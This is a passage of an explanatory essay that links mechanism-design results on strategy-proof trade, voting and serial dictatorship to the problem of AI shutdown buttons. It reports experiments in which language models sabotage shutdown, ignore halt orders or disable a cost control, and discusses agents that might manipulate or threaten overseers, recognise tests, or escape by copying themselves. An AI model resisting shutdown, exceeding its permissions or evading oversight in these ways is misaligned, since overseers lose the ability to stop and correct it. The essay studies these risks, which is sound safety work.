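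Other valuations can lead to larger losses. Earlier work had shown only that, in the worst case, the best mechanism captures between 32 and 74 per cent of the ideal gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that it always captures at least half, whatever the distributions of the two traders' valuations, and construct cases in which it captures barely more than that. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) finds that the same guarantee holds when many buyers and sellers can pair up in different ways.

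### Diluting one trader's influence

The loss shrinks as more traders join. A simplified form of an auction that the economist Preston McAfee described in 1992 shows why. Four buyers value a second-hand bicycle at 90, 80, 60 and 40 euros, and four sellers value theirs at 10, 30, 50 and 70. Three trades are worthwhile, with total gains of 140. The auctioneer cancels the least valuable trade, worth 10, then charges the other two buyers 60 each and pays the other two sellers 50 each. These prices equal the valuations of the excluded buyer and seller, so nobody who trades can improve their own price by lying. The auctioneer has 20 euros left over, so the auction needs no subsidy.

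Cancelling the third trade loses 10 of the 140. Since the auctioneer always cancels the least valuable trade, a market with 100 worthwhile trades loses at most 1 per cent of its gains.

The game in which traders split the difference improves even faster as traders are added. In 1994 Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed that with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, the amount by which traders shade their prices shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, and the share of the gains they lose shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*². With ten times as many traders, the lost share falls to about a hundredth of its previous size.

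A larger market encourages honesty in some mechanisms but not in others. In 2019 Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish called a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if honest reporting becomes nearly optimal for everyone as the market grows, provided nobody knows exactly what the others will report. An auction in which all winners pay the same price meets this definition, because one bidder among thousands hardly affects the price. An auction in which each winner pays their own bid doesn't, because a winner could have saved money by bidding a little less, however many people took part.

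Running a million other agents does not reduce an agent's influence over its own shutdown button, just as adding bidders does not reduce a bidder's influence over a price set by their own bid. But overseers can add more buttons. Suppose any one of five people can stop an agent, and the agent could discover 100 facts with the effort it takes to win one of them over. Preventing a press that all five want then takes the effort of discovering 500 facts, while causing a press that none of them wants takes the effort of discovering only 100. If three of the five have to agree, either takes the effort of discovering 300. These figures assume that the agent has to deal with people one at a time. If it can copy itself to a server that none of them controls, having five overseers instead of one doesn't make escape any harder.

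### Lies that are hard to find

Another approach to voting accepts that useful lies exist but tries to make them hard to find. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick described a voting rule under which finding a useful lie is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows everybody else's ballot. Roughly, this means that for every known method that always works, the amount of computation grows explosively as candidates are added. Their rule ranks candidates by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority contests, and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the candidates each one has beaten.

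Many other rules give no such protection. Under the Borda count, a voter can put her favourite first and rank the rest to give each rival as few points as possible. With only three candidates, there are six possible rankings, so a voter can try them all under almost any practical rule.

NP-hardness also concerns only the hardest cases. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan asked how often a voter could gain from a lie chosen at random. They considered rules for three candidates that treat the candidates alike and differ from every dictatorship on at least a share ε of all possible sets of ballots. If every set of ballots is equally likely, and a random voter replaces her true ranking with a random one, the chance that she gains is at least

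$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of voters and *c* is a positive constant. This chance falls only in proportion to the size of the electorate, so useful lies never become as rare as, say, a correct guess at an encryption key. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel later proved a similar result for four or more candidates, and Mossel and Miklós Rácz removed the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike. Real voters' rankings are not uniformly random, so these bounds are only a rough guide to actual elections.

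The results weaken the case for relying on an agent being unable to find a way around its shutdown button. A proof that finding a way around is hard in general would not show that it is hard for the particular button an engineer has built, and the agent needs to find only one weakness in that button.

A barrier can still work if manipulation takes more effort than it is worth to the agent. Suppose staying on is worth 450 facts to an agent, but the easiest way to ensure it takes effort that could have found 600. The agent then leaves the button alone. If it becomes twice as productive at everything except manipulation, those figures rise to 900 and 1,200, and it still leaves the button alone. If it also finds a method that takes half the effort, it would give up only 600 facts to gain 900, so it manipulates.

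General productivity therefore matters less than the skills an agent would need to get around a shutdown button, such as persuading people and breaking into computers. Those skills have been improving along with other abilities. Overseers can respond with better security, but they have to keep ahead of each new model without knowing how much it would sacrifice to stay on. Because limited ability may protect people from one generation of agents but not the next, it is a poor basis for a permanent guarantee, and each new model needs to be tested again.

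### When the surroundings change slightly

Designers could also start from an agent that does shut down and ask how much can change before it stops doing so. Gunter and colleagues put a number on this for language models. If an agent's situation changes by a small enough amount δ, the probability that it eventually shuts down falls by less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)s\,\delta,$$

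where *s* is the number of shutdown states and λ is closer to 1 the longer the agent tends to run before shutting down. Very roughly, 1/(1 − λ) is the number of steps it takes.

With one shutdown state and about ten steps, the bound is 110δ, so a change of size 0.0001 can lower the probability of shutdown by about one percentage point. With 100 steps, the bound is 10,100δ, and the same change could take the probability from 100 per cent to zero. δ also adds up shifts across all the states the agent might encounter, and a language model can encounter a vast number. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorem permits may be too small to matter in practice.

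More capable models make the problem worse. The theorem uses the distance between two inputs inside the model, and a model that gets better at telling tests from real use will represent them as further apart. Developers can at least measure this distance and check whether it grows.

The theorem covers changes in an agent's surroundings but not in the agent itself, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a model that has had further training. Gunter and colleagues suggest extending it by comparing a model's outputs before and after training. They also count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists at first. By that standard, any agent would count as safe if it had a tiny chance of shutting down at every step.

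### Measured rates

Without a usable bound, researchers have to measure how often agents fail. In the most extensive experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues interrupted thirteen models while they solved maths problems. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the experiment included more than 100,000 trials, and some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs even when told to allow it. Wording made a large difference. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown should happen even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that it took priority over literally any other instruction.

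Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda wrote in 2025, examines the effect of wording more closely. They built a similar test, in which asking for the third problem brings a warning that the next request will shut the model down. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it made that request straight away, which is stricter than counting successful sabotage. The table shows how often it did so in 1,000 runs of each version:

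| What the user's message tells the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown warning and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the two clearest messages, in 500 runs each. When the shutdown order arrived only after they had finished the maths, all three models complied every time, even without the clarified instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their task and didn't know which instruction took priority, so the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive.

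A commenter on their post interpreted this differently, and thought the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but had given more weight to a clear instruction. Developers can write such an instruction for shutdown, but not for every harmful action that might be useful to an agent.

The shutdown theorems don't depend on a survival drive either. An agent that cares only about its maths problems prefers being left on to being shut down halfway through, and the First Theorem requires only that preference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is therefore compatible with the theorem. Their clarified instructions may work by changing the preference, since a model that puts the user's latest priorities first no longer prefers to finish the problems.

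A model can also understand an order to stop and still carry on. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check to run and sent a halt order after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, never stopped in 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it came as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but only after finishing the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the order was in the command output.

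Munirathinam then wrapped the agents in software that ended the session as soon as a halt order appeared. All 120 runs across six models stopped, compared with 23 per cent when the same models had to choose to stop. This is one way of restricting what an agent can reach, and it works only while everything the agent does passes through the software.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied what makes resistance more likely. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a forbidden or restricted shortcut. In one task, an automatic cost control is about to end a training run. The model can save its work and ask for an extension, or it can disable the control. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5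 never took it.

Each task came in eight versions, which differed in one respect at a time. Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved procedure could succeed, and in 37 of 210 when that procedure was blocked and only the shortcut could finish the task. Telling them the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, they used it in 8.1 per cent of runs if it helped with the task and in 0.5 per cent if it didn't.

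This pattern fits agents that break rules mainly when doing so gets them something. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to give agents an approved way to report that they are stuck. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the blocked procedure, shortcuts fell from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18 when the models had this option. Reminding them of the policy worked equally well.

The newest tests show that a low average failure rate can include much higher rates for particular models and conditions. Biyani and colleagues found an average failure rate of 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions, but Qwen 3.8 27B failed on 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop, and Kimi K3 failed on 7.4 per cent of requests that cited an emergency elsewhere. On one set of software tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 6.1 per cent near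 the end, when less work remained. On another set, Fable 5 never failed when it could check who had sent the request, but it failed 23 per cent of the time when it couldn't.

### What a low rate leaves open

Rates near zero are welcome, but they don't show that an agent violates any of the theorems' conditions. The First Theorem is about attempts to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, and most of these tests give the shutdown order whatever the agent does. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for shutdown would get a perfect score on their test.

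An agent could also meet all six conditions, prefer to stay on, and still behave perfectly in a test that gave it no reason to do otherwise. It might see no way to affect the button, or find that every way takes more effort than the task is worth. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the models' instructions. A model that had learned a different goal in training might have nothing to gain by protecting a software task it was assigned.

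Or the model might recognise that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was about 0.95 or higher on both sets of benchmark tasks. For the recorded developer sessions it was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 for a sample of real use. These sessions are therefore harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark tasks, but the shutdown request makes them look more like tests.

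A model can pass every test and still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, it would pass 1,000 tests in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of what the model will face in use. *The Law of Stop* notes that nobody has measured how often models resist shutdown in the real world.

The assumption matters because very different agents can have the same average. One agent might ignore a random 1 per cent of orders to stop, while another ignores an order whenever finishing its task is worth more than 1,000 facts. If 1 per cent of test tasks are that valuable, both agents score the same. On a year-long research project, the first agent would still obey 99 per cent of orders, but the second may obey none.

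High rates of shutdown resistance need to be interpreted with the same care. In one version of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied only 7 per cent of the time, mostly because nobody had told it what to do about shutdown. An agent that resists because it is confused may also violate the theorems' conditions.

### What a quantitative theorem would have to bound

Thornley's theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions exactly. No trained model has perfectly transitive preferences or is exactly indifferent between two trajectories, and the proofs don't show what follows when an agent nearly meets the conditions. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan addressed a similar problem in voting theory. They showed that under a rule far from dictatorship, a voter must reasonably often be able to gain by lying. A matching result for shutdown would show that an agent that nearly meets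 the conditions and has clear preferences about its shutdown button must manipulate the button in some minimum share of situations.

A bound in the other direction would be more useful to developers. If tests showed that an agent's choices depart from POST or Neutrality by at most some small amount, such a bound would give an upper limit on how likely the agent is to interfere with its shutdown, or on how much it would give up to do so. The second limit may be more useful, because engineers could then try to build a shutdown button that takes more than that to defeat.

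Such a theorem would need a way to measure this departure using only the agent's behaviour, and it would have to specify which situations it covers. Voting theorists can assume that every ranking is equally likely, because they only want to know how often a voter can gain by lying. But an agent partly chooses its own situations, and one that wants to stay on may seek out those in which its shutdown button is easiest to reach. A bound on the average over a fixed set of tests would not cover this behaviour.

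Small chances of interference also add up over repeated occasions. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of interfering on each occasion has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent occasions. If one success lets it escape control permanently, the bound has to apply to the total probability of interference over its whole working life.

The size of each failure matters as well. In the market with one buyer and one seller, 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but the loss is tolerable because those trades are worth little. An agent that weighs the effort of manipulation against the benefit will tend to fail when much is at stake, such as when it is close to finishing a large project that its overseers have decided to stop. If 1 per cent of shutdowns fail, those could include most of the ones that matter, so a useful bound would have to limit the harm from failures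 as well as their frequency.

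## Accepting the conclusion where it does no harm

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a group that wants a strategy-proof voting rule has to accept a dictator. Many colleges use something very similar to assign rooms, though hardly anyone would accept a dictator in an election.

### Choosing in turn

They use a rule called serial dictatorship, in which people choose in some order and each takes their favourite of whatever is left. The four lodgers who drew lots for rooms used it with a random order.

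Suppose three schools have one place left each, and three parents rank them like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | Park | Hillside | Riverside |
| Tomas | Park | Riverside | Hillside |
| Vera | Hillside | Park | Riverside |

If they choose in the order Noor, Tomas, Vera, then Noor takes Park, Tomas takes Riverside and Vera takes Hillside. As with the lodgers, nobody gains by lying. The result is also efficient, which *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) proves by treating the order as a strict priority among people. A change that hurts nobody has to leave Noor with Park, her favourite, and then Tomas with Riverside, which he prefers to Hillside. That leaves Vera with Hillside, so nothing can change.

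Noor is a dictator in the sense that she always gets an outcome she likes best, whatever the others want. But two of the six ways to assign the places give her Park, and she is indifferent between them, so Tomas decides which one happens. Noor settles only where her own child goes, whereas a dictator in an election would choose the outcome for everybody.

This works because each parent cares only about their own child's place. If Noor preferred Hillside but disliked Tomas, she might take Park to keep his son out, and her turn to choose would give her power over him.

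Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that serial dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules for sharing out objects that meet two further conditions:

- Non-bossiness: nobody can change what others get without changing what they get themselves.
- Neutrality (unrelated to Thornley's condition): the names of the objects make no difference.

Svensson shows that when people already own the objects and can refuse to take part, the best rule is instead a kind of exchange, which ends when no group could do better by trading among themselves.

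Real allocations often come with further limits, such as two siblings who must attend the same school. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that a slightly looser rule, sequential dictatorship, works under any such limit. In this rule, what the early choosers take can affect who goes next. It is always efficient, and even a group of people can't gain by lying together. In many situations no other rule has both properties.

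### What late choosers lose

The person who chooses first gets their favourite, the second gets one of their top two, and so on, so the last person is guaranteed nothing better than their least favourite. If Tomas chooses first, Noor second and Vera third, Vera's child goes to Riverside, her last choice, and would go there however much she minded. Drawing lots for the order gives everyone the same chance beforehand, but somebody still has to go last.

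The unfairness grows when people take several things each. Suppose two students need two courses each and value them as follows:

| | Negotiation | Finance | Marketing | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yara | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Felix | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

If Yara chooses both her courses first, she takes Negotiation and Finance, worth 13 to her, and Felix gets courses worth 3 to him. If a coin toss decides who chooses first, each can expect courses worth 8 on average. If they instead pick one course at a time and reverse the order for the second round, Yara takes Negotiation, Felix takes Finance and Marketing, and Yara gets History. Her courses are then worth 11 to her, and his are worth 12 to him.

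Harvard Business School uses a draft of this kind to allocate courses. Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, found that students manipulated the draft and that this made them significantly worse off overall, though still better off than under a serial dictatorship with a random order. They attribute the dictatorship's worse result to what they call callousness, as when Yara chooses first and takes a course she barely wants and Felix badly needs. Accepting a dictator does little harm when each person takes one object, but much more when the first person to choose can take several.

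### Agents that want to be shut down

The First Theorem also leaves an unwelcome choice between agents that resist shutdown and agents that seek it. Some researchers keep all six of the theorem's conditions and choose agents that seek shutdown, arguing that an agent that switches itself off is less dangerous than one that nobody can switch off.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a small change to the rewards can turn one kind into the other. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run, and some variants of it. In their model, a dead agent receives no further reward, so death is worth zero. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.7 at each of the next ten steps. Staying alive is worth 7, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive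 is worth −3, so it prefers death. Subtracting a constant makes no difference when every plan runs for the same length of time, but here it changes the agent from avoiding shutdown to preferring it.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid certain death if its rewards are positive, and seek death whenever it can if they are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, because the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

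Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown an agent's only final goal. People would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them when the agent completed a task, so the agent would work in order to be switched off. If it became able to get past the obstacles by itself, it would shut down, and its designers would learn that it had a dangerous ability.

They see another advantage in shutdown as a goal, which is that an agent can't keep acting once it has achieved it. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips might make a million, be 99.999 per cent sure it had succeeded, and still have a reason to make more in case it had miscounted. An agent whose goal is to shut down also can't wrongly believe that it has done so, since anything that has beliefs is still running.

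Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as using less than a certain amount of computing power, and reward the agent in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button. But they note that the agent might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disable the button so that the agent could press it again.

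*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a related failure. A reward function learned from people's choices tends to reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on such a reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An agent meant to seek shutdown could similarly keep repeating a step towards shutdown and never shut down. If shutting down gives a reward of 100 once and lifting the cover of the shutdown button gives 5 each time, the agent gets more reward from lifting the cover 21 times than from shutting down.

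### Shutdown first, work second

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the agent a first goal of getting itself shut down and a second goal of doing a useful job if it can't. Much as with the parents, the second goal matters only when all the agent's options give it the same chance of shutdown. The agent therefore works if it is too weak to reach its off switch and shuts itself down if it can reach it.

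But exact ties are rare, as the repair agent showed, so this agent would spend another hour looking for a way to shut down even if the chance of success were one in a billion. Conitzer recognises that an agent might waste its time like this, and expects that designers can arrange things so that giving up and working soon becomes its best option.

One way to do this would be to give shutdown a finite weight. If shutdown counts for as much as 1,000 hours of work, the agent keeps looking only while an hour's search has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of success. But a weight that low might lead a very productive agent to put off shutdown to finish its job, which the ordering was supposed to prevent.

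### Threats

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the incentive exists, but argue that designers can recover when an agent acts on it. For example, an agent meant to draw cute animals might produce disturbing pictures instead to get somebody to switch it off. Its designers can switch it off and then build a version that gains less from misbehaving.

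For example, the designers could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the agent's computing power until it is still running but can no longer manipulate anyone. The agent would then get the full shutdown it wants sooner by doing its job. This seems a good answer as long as the designers still control the agent's computing power.

Readers of an early draft by Goldstein and Robinson worried about harms much worse than disturbing pictures. One reader compared two agents that threaten to blow up a building. The first wants 100 dollars for a staples factory. People will probably try to shut it down, which would stop it making staples, so the threat is risky for the agent. The second wants to be shut down, so the same response gives it what it wants. The reader added that such an agent might cause harm without threatening first, since people are more likely to switch off an agent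 that has already hurt somebody.

Another reader replied that people should commit to switching off a shutdown-seeking agent as soon as it makes a plausible threat. That would protect people by giving the agent no reason to carry out the threat. But the agent would then make threats whenever that took less effort than its job, so it would get little work done.

### Damage on the way

An agent might also do harm while making sure that its shutdown succeeds. Conitzer mentions that it could create other AI systems to check that it was really off, spend months making the world more favourable to its plan, or even help similar agents to shut down, on the theory that agents who reason alike will do the same for it.

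Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that fears it will get only one chance to shut down and so tries to disempower people first. They reply that people might stop such an attempt, so the agent would do better to just try to shut down. People who noticed what it was doing could also let it shut down at once.

That reply is convincing if the agent worries only that its attempt will fail, but weaker if the agent wants to stay off permanently, because people can turn it back on after a simple shutdown. One reader of the draft pointed out that such an agent has a reason to disempower humanity before it shuts down. Giving the agent the goal of a temporary shutdown doesn't clearly help, since Goldstein and Robinson note that it might then set up defences to protect itself while it was off. The safest goal would be to shut down soon, with no concern for what happens afterwards.

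Conitzer would word the goal so that the agent has to shut down by pressing a particular button, quickly and with little effect on anything else. Researchers have developed ways to discourage side effects, which would help, but he acknowledges that such a goal is hard to specify precisely.

### Stopping when people need it most

A shutdown-seeking agent stops working when it becomes able to switch itself off, which may be when it is most useful. Goldstein and Robinson regard this as the purpose of the design, because an agent capable enough to overcome the obstacles to switching itself off is also too capable for its overseers to control. They recognise that firms may avoid a safeguard that reduces what their systems can do, and that a few firms without it could create serious risks.

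Conitzer describes a worse case, in which an agent fails to find a way to shut down for a long time, people come to depend on it for many things, and then it succeeds. People might go back to an earlier version, but if the agent succeeded because of a widely publicised discovery, the earlier version might now be able to shut down too. Conitzer suggests giving the agent only routes to shutdown that it will either find immediately or never find. This lowers the risk of a sudden shutdown after years of use, but a change in the world could still open a new route.

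### Switching it back on

After a shutdown, developers can study what happened, or they can make the button harder to reach and start again. Conitzer warns that if they keep making the button harder to reach, they will eventually have an agent that is dangerous and still can't shut itself down.

He makes the problem explicit in an informal theorem. For every dangerous level of ability, he assumes that:

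- some lower level is enough for the agent to reach its off switch;
- developers will test an agent between those two levels before building a stronger one;
- that agent will shut itself down immediately;
- developers will then stop building stronger agents.

Under these assumptions, nobody ever builds a dangerous agent, because an earlier agent would have shut down and ended the work. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses them to show where the plan could fail. The last assumption is about how the developers behave, which no choice of goal for the agent can guarantee.

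Stopped systems sometimes return with better safeguards. According to *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US government order, and restored full access within three weeks, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. But the law seldom requires this. *The Law of Stop* examines forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, and finds that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping and that none fully settles when a stopped system may resume.

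Developers could also weaken the safeguard without meaning to. If they discard versions that keep shutting down and develop the ones that stay on, they select against the goal they tried to instil.

### When shutdown-seeking is harmless

Noor's turn does little harm to anyone because she takes one place, needs nobody's help to take it, and doesn't care who gets the others. A shutdown-seeking agent can be equally harmless if it has a button it can press by itself, its work can stop at any time, and it has no interest in what happens once it is off.

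But an agent that can easily press its own button does no work. To get any work out of it, designers have to keep the button out of reach, and then people may be the easiest way to get it pressed. Suppose an agent chooses whichever route to shutdown takes the least effort, measured here in hours:

| Agent's ability | Finish the job | Reach the button alone | Frighten people into pressing it | What it does |
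|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | Works |
| Medium | 8 | 40 | 4 | Frightens people |
| High | 6 | 1 | 2 | Shuts itself down |

The proposal is safe only if designers can avoid the middle row, so that at every level of ability, frightening people takes more effort than one of the other routes. Conitzer would make sure that any agent able to manipulate people can reach the button more easily than it can manipulate them, but he admits that "we may not be able to get all such judgments exactly right".

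A mistake matters least in a laboratory, where the agent has little power and nobody relies on its work. It matters far more if the agent runs a hospital's records or an electricity network, because a sudden shutdown can hurt people even if the agent never threatens them. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test a development process, then using that process to build agents with other goals for general use. These later agents wouldn't try to get themselves switched off, but they would no longer shut down on becoming dangerous, and many would have the usual reason to stay on.
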